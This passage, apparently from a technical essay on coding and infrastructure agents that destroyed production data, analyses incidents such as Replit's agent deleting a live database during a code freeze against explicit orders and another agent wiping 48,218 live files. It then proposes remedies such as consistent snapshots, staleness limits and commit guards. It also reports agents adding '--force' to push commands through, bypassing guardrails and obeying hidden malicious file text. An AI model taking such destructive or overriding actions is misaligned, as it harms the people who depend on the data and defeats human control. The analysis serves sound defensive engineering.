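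Neither side says how Kiro assessed the environment. It may have mistaken it for one nobody was using. It may have taken into account that customers depended on it but expected the rebuild to take minutes, since replacing a component is an ordinary repair when code describes how to build it. Or it may have assessed the situation correctly and still made a bad decision. Amazon's internal review of the outage might settle the question, but outsiders don't know what Kiro had read, so they can't count this incident as evidence for or against stale context as a cause.

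More is known about the other failures. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro used the engineer's permissions, and the change did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally do. Amazon also says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. The engineer must therefore have either changed that setting or approved the deletion, which are different mistakes. Someone who approved a clearly described plan to delete a live environment would bear much of the blame, even if Kiro's context was stale.

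### The wiped Supabase database, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database, which was hosted on Supabase. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. It is my fault") (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer was reworking some pages and let the agent explore the code, run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent emptied the database within about ten minutes.

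The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with an application's code and stores each structural change in a file called a migration. The agent ran "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a structure. To work out the structure that the migrations produce, Prisma replays them in a scratch database called a shadow database, which it first empties without a confirmation prompt. The agent had supplied the production database's address for the shadow database.

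Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the agent may instead have known that the address belonged to production and not known that Prisma would wipe the database at whatever address it received. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) fits both explanations, because it records only which address the agent supplied. If the second is correct, the agent lacked a fact about the tool, and could have wiped the database even if its view of the database, users and scheduled jobs was current.

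Either way, the answer was easy to find in Prisma's documentation, which warns against using the same address for the real and shadow databases because doing so might delete all the data.

Outdated material played a smaller part. The project's migrations folder had fallen behind the real database, so when Prisma rebuilt the structure from it after the wipe, it restored only 20 of the 22 tables, all empty. The two missing tables had held blog posts and access keys. With a current folder, Prisma would have restored all 22 tables, but still without their data. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews, but the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

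Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that the tools, rather than the agents, are at fault in such cases. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version without a shadow database, but the argument is fair here, since few engineers would expect a command named "diff" to erase anything. Madden also cites a case in which a request to change one field led to 87 tables being dropped, because a settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check for this. Many tools make such failures more likely by naming the override in their error messages, because an agent trying to make the command succeed reads "use --force" and adds the flag.

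### Broken instructions with and without a false picture

Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Unlike in cases of stale context, no missing fact explains the deletion, because the agent already had Jason Lemkin's order to touch nothing.

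A more recent case looks similar on the surface. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, test repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. One of its 11 jobs had to rebuild an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location. These led to the developer's live files. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the junctions and, in under two minutes, deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete.

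This agent also broke its instructions, but apparently without knowing it. It tried to clean up a test folder and was wrong about where the folder's contents were stored. Listing the junctions before deleting anything would have helped. A reminder to leave the originals alone probably would not have, because the agent thought it was already doing so.

### Missing facts, permissions, guesses and human error

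The table applies the same questions to these incidents and to two that involved outdated records, the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club and the old wiki page at Amazon. Most of the answers in the last two columns are inferences.

| Incident | What the agent lacked or had wrong | Had a fact gone stale? | Would the true fact have prevented it? | Would narrower access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
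| PocketOS | Which environment used the volume | No | Probably | Yes |
| Kiro | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Supabase, July 2026 | Which database it was, or what Prisma would do to it | Only in the rebuild | Probably | Yes |
| Replit | Nothing relevant | No | No | Yes |
| Deleted live files | Where the folders led | No | Probably | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Which resources the state file listed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
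| Amazon wiki | Unknown, but from an old page | Yes | Probably | Unknown |

In five of the seven incidents, the agent would probably have done no harm with one more fact in its context. Facts that were stale in the strict sense were a main cause in only two. More often, the agent had never established which system a volume, address or folder led to. None of the seven closely resembles billing-archive, where the agent knew exactly which database it was deleting but was wrong about who needed it.

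A survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by 1Password, which sells password management, includes a clearer example of staleness. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. The company kept almost no logs for accounts that don't belong to people, so the cause took a long time to find.

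Narrower access looks like the better remedy in the table, since it would have prevented at least six of the seven incidents. A token limited to domains could not have deleted the PocketOS volume, whatever the agent believed. The 1Password survey suggests that excessive access is common. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data they weren't approved to access, and 40% of developers gave agents access that stayed live after the task ended. Among developers who use agents, 33% reported a security incident tied to accounts with too many privileges. That figure covers all "non-human" accounts, including ordinary scripts, so it doesn't show how many incidents involved an agent.

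But permissions can explain only why an agent was able to do something, not why it chose to. They also protect less when the agent's task is to delete things. An agent told to remove unused databases must be allowed to delete databases, and billing-archive would be on its list. Missing context accounts for only part of the record so far, but this limit on what permissions can prevent is the best argument for taking it seriously. The well-known accidents involved agents that should not have had the access they used. As companies give agents such access on purpose, mistaken beliefs will probably account for a larger share of the incidents that still happen.

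Another explanation is that the agents guessed too readily. At PocketOS, in the Supabase case and in the junctions case, the agent could probably have found the answer in seconds with one or two read-only commands, so missing information is a poor excuse. Experiments partly support this explanation. Nakayashiki's models seldom opened the source that mattered, but the agents in the calendar experiment did check once the instruction was placed next to the request. This suggests that developers can change the tendency to guess.

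But an agent can't check everything, and it has to suspect a gap before it looks for the missing fact. The agent in the billing-archive story did check, and both of its sources were misleading. A rule to check before deleting would have prevented the PocketOS deletion but not the billing-archive one, because that agent also needed to know where to look.

An agent may also fail to act on a fact it knows. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, says that models recognised phishing almost perfectly in the company's tests, but that recognising it doesn't make an agent stop mid-task. The entries marked "probably" in the table depend on the assumption that the agent would have acted on the fact if it had known it. Replit's agent did not follow an explicit instruction, so that assumption could be wrong in some of the other cases.

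Amazon attributes the Kiro outage to human error, arguing that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. This is correct, though incomplete. People also make the decisions that expose a system to an agent. Crane's company stored the token, Grigorev let the destroy command proceed at DataTalks.Club, and the Supabase developer gave an agent unrestricted access to a live database. The safeguards Amazon added after the outage, including mandatory peer review for production access, also make sense if the cause was human error.

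Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) offers some support from a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix. Among companies that had an insider incident in the past year, careless or accidental acts by staff were the largest cause, at 43% of incidents on average, followed by deliberate abuse by staff at 29% and AI or other autonomous systems at 28%. But the survey doesn't include the number of actions people and AI systems each took, so it can't show which makes more mistakes per action.

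The misconfigured role made it possible to delete the environment, but Amazon's argument doesn't account for the decision to do so. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have tried a smaller repair first. To support its claim that AI was a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that people with that role choose deletion about as often. It told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements include no error rates.

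These explanations are mostly compatible. At PocketOS, the agent lacked a fact, guessed instead of checking, and held a token that was far too powerful because a page was badly designed and the founder didn't know what the token could do. Fixing any one of these problems would probably have saved the database. To prevent a repeat, a company can therefore start with whichever is easiest to fix, usually the token.

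### What the incident counts can show

The largest count comes from the security vendor Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), which collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

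They sort the cases mainly by impact:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails and escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disrupted services and physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The 65 deletions include wiped personal files and git histories as well as databases, and the disrupted services include stranded robotaxis. Only the first category resembles a cause, and its total doesn't show how often permissions were to blame. For example, Halamish and Tokarev discuss PocketOS under deletions, although the incident couldn't have happened without an overly powerful token. They conclude that most failures came from agents that put finishing the task ahead of security, but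 they don't report how many cases fit that description.

Some of the details are also doubtful. More than a month after Crane and Railway said that the PocketOS data was back, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost. Any count that draws on trackers and press reports may also include duplicates. The AI Incident Database attaches three reports to its Supabase entry, and one of them dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on July 30. Because of that later date, a less careful compiler could easily have counted the incident twice.

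Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code. That is plausible, but more use, more mistakes per use and more press attention would each produce the same rise, and the count does not include how many tasks agents completed safely.

*The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse* sorts reports on 13 agent products into seven causes. The reports cover 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated exploits and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Three of the causes concern the model, which may take a wrong action, ignore its instructions or obey malicious text hidden in a file. Two concern the surrounding software, whose access policies may fail and whose sandboxes or rollback systems may have gaps. The last two concern users, who approve everything automatically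 or can't tell what a long command will do.

The model was the root cause in 58% of reports, and the surrounding software was involved in 78%, so many reports had more than one cause. Access policies were too loose or too strict in 130 of the 290 reports. These figures give some support to those who blame permissions.

None of the seven causes is stale or incomplete context, but at least two could include such cases. "Wrong action" includes commands that don't do what the model predicted, which would cover the Prisma command and probably the PocketOS request. "Instructions ignored" includes rules that the software dropped when it compressed the context. One of the study's general findings is that agents have limited information about the files they change. To learn how often stale or incomplete context caused the damage, somebody would have to reread the reports and check what each agent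 had read.

The study also leaves out cases in which a user explicitly asked for the destructive action and the agent carried it out correctly. This is sensible for a study of misuse, but it would exclude one form of the billing-archive accident, in which an engineer reads the outdated wiki page and tells the agent to delete the database, and the agent does so.

A shorter list from Adversa AI, another security vendor, covers nine cases in fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. Adversa AI estimates that perhaps half happened because users had switched off the safeguards. In most cases the agent had a reasonable aim, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from details such as how the command line interpreted a quotation mark or a tilde. In these cases, as in the second reading of the Supabase wipe, the agent was wrong about how its tools worked, and more recent information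 about the system would not have corrected the mistake.

All these counts probably miss accidents like the billing-archive deletion more often than accidents like the one at PocketOS. In the file study, users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, and later in 10%. PocketOS's customers were at the rental counter the next morning, but Finance might not find out about billing-archive for 61 days, and the first sign would be a failed job in another department. The engineer who investigated might record a missing database or a broken report without connecting it to an agent's cost-cutting task two months earlier. Halamish and Tokarev point out that companies have little reason to publish access problems and leaked secrets, and the same is true of these deletions. The lack of public cases in which an agent deleted a rarely used database is therefore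 weak evidence that such deletions are rare.

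## Building one consistent view before acting

An agent can read every source just before it acts and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose that only two services, X and Y, could need the billing-archive database, and that the quarter-end job runs on X. At 10:00 the agent scans Y's configuration and finds no reference to the database. At 10:01 a migration script moves the job from X to Y, adding the reference to Y and then removing it from X. At 10:02 the agent scans X and finds no reference. It concludes that nothing uses billing-archive, although at least one service referred to it at every moment.

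As in the earlier example of the two schedulers, each result was correct when the agent read it. Scanning Y again at 10:03 would reveal the job, but the agent could miss it again if another script had moved it back by then.

Some simple algebra shows when this can happen. Say the agent reads Y at time r_Y and X at a later time r_X, while Y gains the reference at time g and X drops it at time d. The agent misses the job only if r_Y < g and d < r_X, which requires

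d − g < r_X − r_Y.

The agent can miss the reference only if both services hold it at the same time for less than the interval between the agent's two reads. If an engineer leaves the old entry on X for a day after the move, disabled but still naming billing-archive, any scan that takes less than a day will find a reference to the database.

The accident is very unlikely for one job and a two-minute scan, but agents on long tasks may read related sources hours apart. If a company moves 20 jobs a day between two schedulers, half in each direction, an agent that reads the schedulers three hours apart will miss 1.25 jobs per pass on average. None of the seven incidents clearly happened this way, though few investigators would think to look for it.

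### Which views are possible

A snapshot is consistent if, whenever it contains an event, it also contains every event that caused it. The move consists of two events. The script removes the reference from X only because Y already has it, so Y's gain is a cause of X's loss. That leaves four possible snapshots:

| Events in the snapshot | X has the reference | Y has the reference | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
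| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Y gains it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y gains it, X drops it | No | Yes | Yes |
| X drops it | No | No | No |

The last row shows the agent's view. Its 10:02 reading of X includes the loss, but its 10:00 reading of Y doesn't include the gain that caused it. This is the only row with no reference to billing-archive, so any consistent snapshot would have saved the database. Scanning X at 10:00 and Y at 10:02 would also have worked, because the agent would have found both references. But the agent can't choose the safe order without knowing which way a job is about to move.

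### Recording a system that keeps changing

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a way to record a consistent snapshot of a distributed system without stopping it. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. It takes several photographers, who can't all take their pictures at the same instant or make the birds hold still.

In one of their examples, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender before the token leaves and the channel just after, the combined record contains two tokens. If the observer records the channel before the token leaves and the sender after, the record contains none. The missing reference to billing-archive results from the same error as the missing token.

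Their method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work:

1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state at once, records that channel as empty, and sends markers of its own.
3. If a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records the messages that arrived on that channel in between.

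Suppose X sends the job to Y and deletes its own copy only after Y confirms that it has added the job. Y begins a snapshot at 10:00, before adding the job, so it records that it has no reference and sends X a marker. Y then adds the job and sends the confirmation at 10:01. The method assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent, so X receives the marker first and records its state while it still has the reference.

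The recorded state may be one that the system was never in, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have reached it from the state at the start of the recording, and could have gone from it to the state at the end. That is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as "this computation has finished". "Nothing refers to billing-archive" is not stable, because a finance engineer can add a reference at any time. A snapshot without references therefore doesn't prove that there are still none when the recording ends.

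The method also requires every causal link between events to pass through a channel that carries markers. If an engineer waits for the job to appear on Y's web page and then deletes it from X by hand, the engineer is the only link between the two events, and no marker records it. An agent also can't make a company's schedulers and cloud services forward markers, so it needs a method that works with their existing interfaces.

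### Reading every source as of one time

If each source keeps its past versions, the agent can query them all as of the same moment. X's configuration contains the quarter-end job as of 10:00, and Y's contains it as of 10:02. The agent finds the job in at least one place whichever moment it picks.

Google offers such a read for its inventory of cloud resources. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for exporting that inventory, a customer can request a snapshot for any time in the past 35 days, and an export usually finishes within five minutes. Google warns of a "volatile window", during which delays in collecting and indexing data can make the same query return different results. An agent can avoid that window by picking an earlier read time, but then it misses the newest changes. It also has to request the resources' contents, because the default export contains only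 their names and wouldn't show that a job's settings mention billing-archive.

The sources' clocks must roughly agree. If they differ by two minutes, asking both services for their state at 10:00 returns states two minutes apart, and the inequality above applies again.

Some sources keep a log of changes instead of full past versions. An agent can scan such a source as usual, check the log for changes made during the scan, and start again if a reference moved. Google Cloud's *Get asset histories* explains how to compare a resource's records between a start time and an end time, and Microsoft keeps 14 days of configuration changes in Azure Resource Graph. This is probably the easiest remedy to add to an existing agent, but it helps only if both services write to a log and the log is up to date.

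### The same mistake in a program's memory

Programmers met this problem decades ago in garbage collection, the automatic recycling of memory a program no longer needs. A collector starts from the roots, a fixed set of places the program can always reach. It follows every reference from there, marks the memory it finds, and recycles the rest. Early collectors paused the program while they worked.

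*On-the-fly garbage collection* (Dijkstra, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) considers a collector that runs alongside the program, and describes a counterexample with the same structure as the billing-archive scan. Two pieces of memory, A and B, are always reachable. The program keeps moving its only reference to a third piece, C, between them, adding the new reference before it removes the old one. The collector examines one piece at a time, so it may look at A while only B refers to C, and at B while only A does, never find C, and recycle it while the program is still using it.

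Dijkstra and colleagues concluded that the collector can't solve this alone. When the program moves a reference, it has to mark either the reference's new target or its old one. They chose the new target because marking the old one would guarantee that memory discarded during a scan survived the clean-up that followed.

A deployment tool could mark a database such as billing-archive by stamping it with the time whenever the tool adds or removes a reference to it. An agent that started its scan at 10:00 and then saw a stamp from 10:01 would know to start over. Stamping on removal might keep a dead database until the next pass, but that is much less harmful than a wrong deletion. The option that Dijkstra and colleagues rejected may therefore suit infrastructure better than it suited memory. An engineer who edits a configuration by hand would leave no stamp unless the service added one.

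Even experts can get this kind of reasoning wrong. Lamport later recalled that Dijkstra and colleagues had to withdraw their first version after someone found a serious error, although its proof had seemed convincing. Lamport found the error in about 15 minutes when he tried to write a more formal proof.

Identifying unused resources is harder for an infrastructure agent than for a garbage collector. A garbage collector starts from a complete list of roots, but a company may not know that an auditor reads billing-archive. Unreachable memory also stays unreachable, because a program can't recreate a lost reference to it, whereas somebody can create a new reference to an unreferenced database by copying its name from an old email.

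### What to record with each fact

A consistent view depends on the reads that go into it. A strong read returns the latest completed change, while an eventually consistent read may come from a copy that hasn't caught up. AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* gives the example of an agent that sets a product's stock to 500 in a US database while a copy in Mumbai lags two seconds behind. A second agent reads zero from the copy and stops the sale. Amazon's Aurora database can make a read wait until the copy has caught up to the moment the read began, and AWS recommends strong reads for permissions, security policies and financial records. A decision to delete a database presumably needs strong reads too.

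An eventually consistent source can also wrongly report that something doesn't exist. Microsoft's *Azure Resources Graph (ARG) GET/LIST API* states that Azure's index can return "404 Not Found" for a resource created a second or two earlier. Microsoft advises customers to retry or to query the service that owns the resource.

Strong reads would not have prevented the error at 10:02, since each scan already returned the latest state of the one service it read. The agent also needs to know when each fact was true, so that it can tell which facts were true at the same time. CNCF's account of the Bengaluru meeting argues that the record of each agent decision should identify the exact snapshot the agent used, so that engineers can reconstruct the decision.

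Each kind of fact also needs its own maximum age. If a fact changes at random, λ times a day on average, the chance that it has changed after a days is 1 − e^(−λa), or about λa when λa is small. To keep that chance below p, the agent should reject the fact once it is older than about p/λ days. With p at 1%, a job list that people edit ten times a day expires after 0.001 days, or about 90 seconds. A record of who owns a resource expires after about a week if the owner changes every two years. The limit for the job list is conservative, because most of those edits don't involve billing-archive.

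Suppose the agent has to decide at 10:02. Its view might look like this:

| Question | Source | True as of | Maximum age | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything connected? | The database | 10:02 | 10 seconds | No |
| Has anything connected in 93 days? | Monitoring | 10:00 | 1 day | Unknown, because 25 days of readings are missing |
| Does a job in the platform team's account name it? | The team's schedulers | 10:01 | 90 seconds | No |
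| Does a job in finance's account name it? | None connected | Never read | 90 seconds | Unknown |
| Has the company retired it? | Wiki page | A year ago | 30 days | Unknown, because the page is too old |

A sensible rule is to keep the database if any source shows a use, consider deleting it only if every source shows none, and otherwise ask somebody. Here the agent should ask. Without the dates and the word "unknown", it would see only no connections, no jobs and a page describing the database as "retired", which is much the same evidence that led it to delete billing-archive.

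Models can write this rule themselves. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol study 12 of its earlier attempts at database questions and write instructions for later attempts. One instruction was to treat a missing row as "absent" only if the source covers everything it should. An empty result from finance's account would meet that test only if the agent could see all of finance's jobs.

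### Changes that other agents have under way

An up-to-date view of a system can also mislead an agent if another agent is halfway through a change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run packaged programs. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its program. Agent B had to create a canary for one of those services. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of live traffic.

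Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read the service's current version, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that version. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the good version. A's final check did list the canary, but A judged it outside its task.

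Giving each agent its own resources to change would not have helped, because A and B never wrote to the same resource and the fault was in what they had read. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a similar case in which two agents edit different files and the edits merge without a conflict, but the merged result refers to something that no longer exists. If one agent deleted billing-archive while another deployed a job that reads it, a live system would have the same kind of broken reference.

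*Tracking State Footprints* proposes that agents declare what they will read and change, or that the software coordinating them work this out. Lyu and colleagues built coordinating software that gives the agents a fixed order and tracks what each tool call reads and writes. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the software adds the new value to the later agent's context. The later agent's model then decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that relied on the old value. This is more useful than the alerts that Liu and colleagues tested, which left out the new contents.

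On ten tasks designed to make agents conflict, uncoordinated agents succeeded in 13% of trials. With the layer, their success rate was within 5% of what they achieved working one at a time, and they finished 1.4 times as fast but used 15% more tokens. In 5% of trials, a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered.

If the migration script had declared that it was moving the quarter-end job, the agent could have marked the references on X and Y as unknown until the script finished. But the layer works only if every change passes through it, and a finance engineer using a web console would bypass it. Ordinary automation may bypass it too. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a Cisco executive points to a 2025 failure at AWS's DynamoDB database service that happened without an AI agent. A delayed system wrote an old configuration over a newer one just as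 another system's clean-up ran.

### A standing graph or live queries

An agent can query each service when it needs an answer, or it can consult a graph of resources and their links that software keeps up to date. Azure supports both approaches. Its management layer notifies the graph of each change, and Microsoft also runs regular full scans to catch missed notifications and changes made outside that layer. The graph is typically a few seconds behind, but a change that doesn't trigger a notification may not appear until the next scan.

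Live queries return the current state, but finding everything that uses a database takes many of them. Microsoft built a faster lookup on top of the graph because customers were hitting the limits on live reads. This lookup is limited to about 4,000 calls a minute, so checking 5,000 resources one by one still takes 75 seconds, and a reference can move in that time. The ordinary graph query has a lower limit of 15 every five seconds, but a single query can search all of a customer's subscriptions. The graph therefore gives facts that are closer together in time, though live reads of individual resources are fresher.

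However, a graph query doesn't guarantee a consistent snapshot. Microsoft attaches an indexing time to each resource it returns, which suggests that two records can date from different moments. If the graph recorded the job's removal from X before its addition to Y, a query in between would find no reference. An agent could reduce this risk by repeating the query a minute later. Microsoft recommends combining the graph with live reads when accuracy is critical. Before a deletion, an agent could use the graph to find everything that might be linked to billing-archive, then read those few services live.

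Standing context takes time and money to build. In tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol took 57 minutes and $9.60 to write a detailed description of 12 sets of databases. The agent later spent less time exploring, but its accuracy fell slightly, possibly because it relied on the description too much. A much shorter set of instructions aimed at accuracy cost $1.09 and raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. The agent only answered questions about data in these tests, but relying on a description instead of checking is a plausible danger in operations too.

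Patel and colleagues list three policies for keeping such context current. The software can ensure every agent sees the latest approved version before it starts, let updates spread gradually, or recheck an entry only when an agent uses it. They haven't measured how the policies compare. Rechecking on use seems to suit deletions, because nobody needs an exact list of billing-archive's users until somebody proposes to delete it.

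### Using a graph to find outdated decisions

A graph can also link an agent's decisions to the facts they rely on. When a fact changes, software follows the links to find the decisions that may need revising, and the agent leaves the rest unchanged. This would fill a gap in Liu and colleagues' Concord, which corrects an outdated observation but not the plan that relied on it.

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested the idea on 120 invented workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation. In each workflow, an agent read records and made a plan, and then the facts changed four times. Exact rules determined the right answer, and a plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right. The table shows the share of correct plans after a change and the total cost relative to recomputing everything.

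| Method | GPT-6 Luna, correct | Cost | GPT-6.1 Sol, correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every decision from all current facts | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recompute from a running summary | 61.1% | 151% | 99.6% | 173% |
| Revise what a keyword search finds | 24.8% | 73% | 24.3% | 78% |
| Revise what a graph of the agent's reads selects | 87.6% | 97% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Revise what a graph with verified links selects | 98.0% | 58% | 100% | 56% |

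The graph built from the agent's own reads reduced the decisions to review from about 15 to fewer than 6. But it cut the cost by only 3% to 10%, because building the graph also uses tokens, and it led to many more wrong plans. Retinraj concludes that such graphs should not unconditionally replace full recomputation. The last row shows that a graph can work well if its links are complete, though the study supplied those links without counting the cost of producing them.

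The links were incomplete because the agent had read only what it needed for its first plan. If supplier A qualified, the agent might never look at suppliers B and C, so the graph would have no link to them if A later became ineligible. This probably explains why the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse with the graph. It read fewer of the relevant records than GPT-6 Luna. That was efficient for the first plan, but its graph lacked more of the links that later changes required.

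Missing links did far more harm than false ones. In a smaller test, removing about 30% of the links reduced the share of correct plans to zero for both models. Adding false links made the agents review more decisions but didn't lower their accuracy. So software that maps a database's users should probably include doubtful links.

Retinraj then gave the graph-building software a directory that listed every record and its fields but left out the values. On 60 new workflows, GPT-6.1 Sol got every plan right, at a 4% lower cost than recomputing everything. GPT-6 Luna still got only 84.8% right, compared with 99.6% when it recomputed everything. The workflows followed explicit rules and the agents took no real actions, so a company's systems would probably be harder to map.

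If an agent decided on billing-archive after reading X and Y, the graph would link that decision only to those two services. If finance then added the job to a third service, a review based on the graph would miss the decision because nothing would link it to that service. Before a deletion, a cost saving of a few percent isn't worth that risk when the agent can afford to recheck everything it has access to.

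### What a consistent view still misses

A consistent view can still omit a user, because it covers only the sources connected to it, and each of those can miss some uses. If nobody has connected the outside auditor's account, reading all the other sources at exactly 10:00 won't show that the auditor uses billing-archive.

A view that was correct when the agent read it can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of June 14 and starts writing a flight booking. While it is writing, the traveller changes the date to June 21, but the agent still books June 14. Models take seconds or minutes to produce an action, and nothing prevents the facts from changing in that time. In Khan's tests with GPT-4o on three kinds of task, this happened in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions.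 Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce those extremes, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the task, but not how often the problem occurs in practice.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that restart jobs, delete files and change access rights. Even if the agent's view of billing-archive is complete and consistent, only a check at the moment of the write can catch a change made after the last read.

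## Checking again at the moment of the change

On the night of October 19, 2025, an outdated check in ordinary automation took down DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure step by step.

Customers reach DynamoDB by name, and DNS translates that name into the addresses of working machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists those machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan, one DNS entry at a time. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force.

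That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The faster Enactor then began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the main entry lost all its addresses. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers fixed it by hand. Customers could not open new connections for almost three hours, and failures in services that depend on DynamoDB continued until the following afternoon.

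The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran. The clean-up treated a plan's age as proof that nothing used it, much as the agent in the billing-archive story treated 30 quiet days as proof. Each DNS update was a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but the check on the plan's age ran before the transaction started. A condition on the write, such as "replace the current plan only if this one has a higher number", would have stopped the old plan from replacing the newer one. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and said that before turning it back on, it would fix the fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

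### How often a fact changes in the gap

Suppose changes to a resource arrive at random, m times a day on average, and an agent acts t days after its last read. The formula used earlier to set a maximum age for each fact gives the chance of at least one change in that time:

1 − e^(−mt).

| Check-to-action gap | One change a day | Ten changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 3 minutes | 0.2% | 2% |
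| 4 hours | 15% | 81% |
| A weekend (64 hours) | 93% | Over 99.9% |

The gap in the billing-archive example was three minutes. Even with a gap that short, an agent that makes a thousand changes a year will, on average, make about two that rely on a fact that has just changed.

Human approval makes the gap much longer. If an agent asks a manager to approve a deletion and waits four hours, a resource that changes once a day has a 15% chance of changing in the meantime. The risk is probably higher, because people make most changes during working hours, which is also when they approve things. If the daily change always happens during an eight-hour working day, a four-hour wait covers half of that day, so mt is 0.5 and the chance is 39%.

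But most changes don't affect the decision. If only one in ten does, the chance of a change that matters during the four-hour wait is 1 − e^(−mt/10), or 1.7%. An agent that restarted after any change would restart 15% of the time, and about nine in ten of those restarts would be unnecessary.

The easiest improvement is to make t smaller by reading again just before acting. Security researchers call the underlying error TOCTOU, short for time of check to time of use. For example, an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before it uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this error in 66 agent tasks, such as banking and booking travel. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged.

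Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, all with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the gaps in the plans. Combining such pairs into a single tool worked much better, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

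With all three defences, the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%. These figures probably count only the gaps the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about 8, or 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, most gaps went unnoticed, and the number of tasks with a detected gap fell from about eight to five. The fused tools are the more useful result. A company could give its agent one tool that looks for connections to billing-archive and deletes the database only if it finds none. A change could still arrive in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the deletion. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who can choose the moment might succeed.

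### Commit guards

To close the gap completely, the system itself has to run the check as part of the write and refuse the change if the check fails. This check is called a commit guard, and the simplest kind compares version numbers.

Kubernetes, the cluster software in the canary example, gives every object a resource version that changes whenever the object does. An agent that replaces an object sends back the version it read. If the object has changed since then, Kubernetes rejects the replacement with the error "409 Conflict". An agent can easily miss this protection when it sends a patch, which alters only some of an object's fields, because Kubernetes checks the version of a patch only if the sender includes one.

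Kubernetes' *Preconditions* lists two optional tests for deletions, one on the object's version and one on its unique ID. The ID test would help with a problem like the one Li and colleagues describe, in which agent A keeps trying to destroy a machine until agent B has built its replacement. If the machines were Kubernetes objects and A's request included the old machine's ID, Kubernetes would refuse to delete the replacement because its ID would be different.

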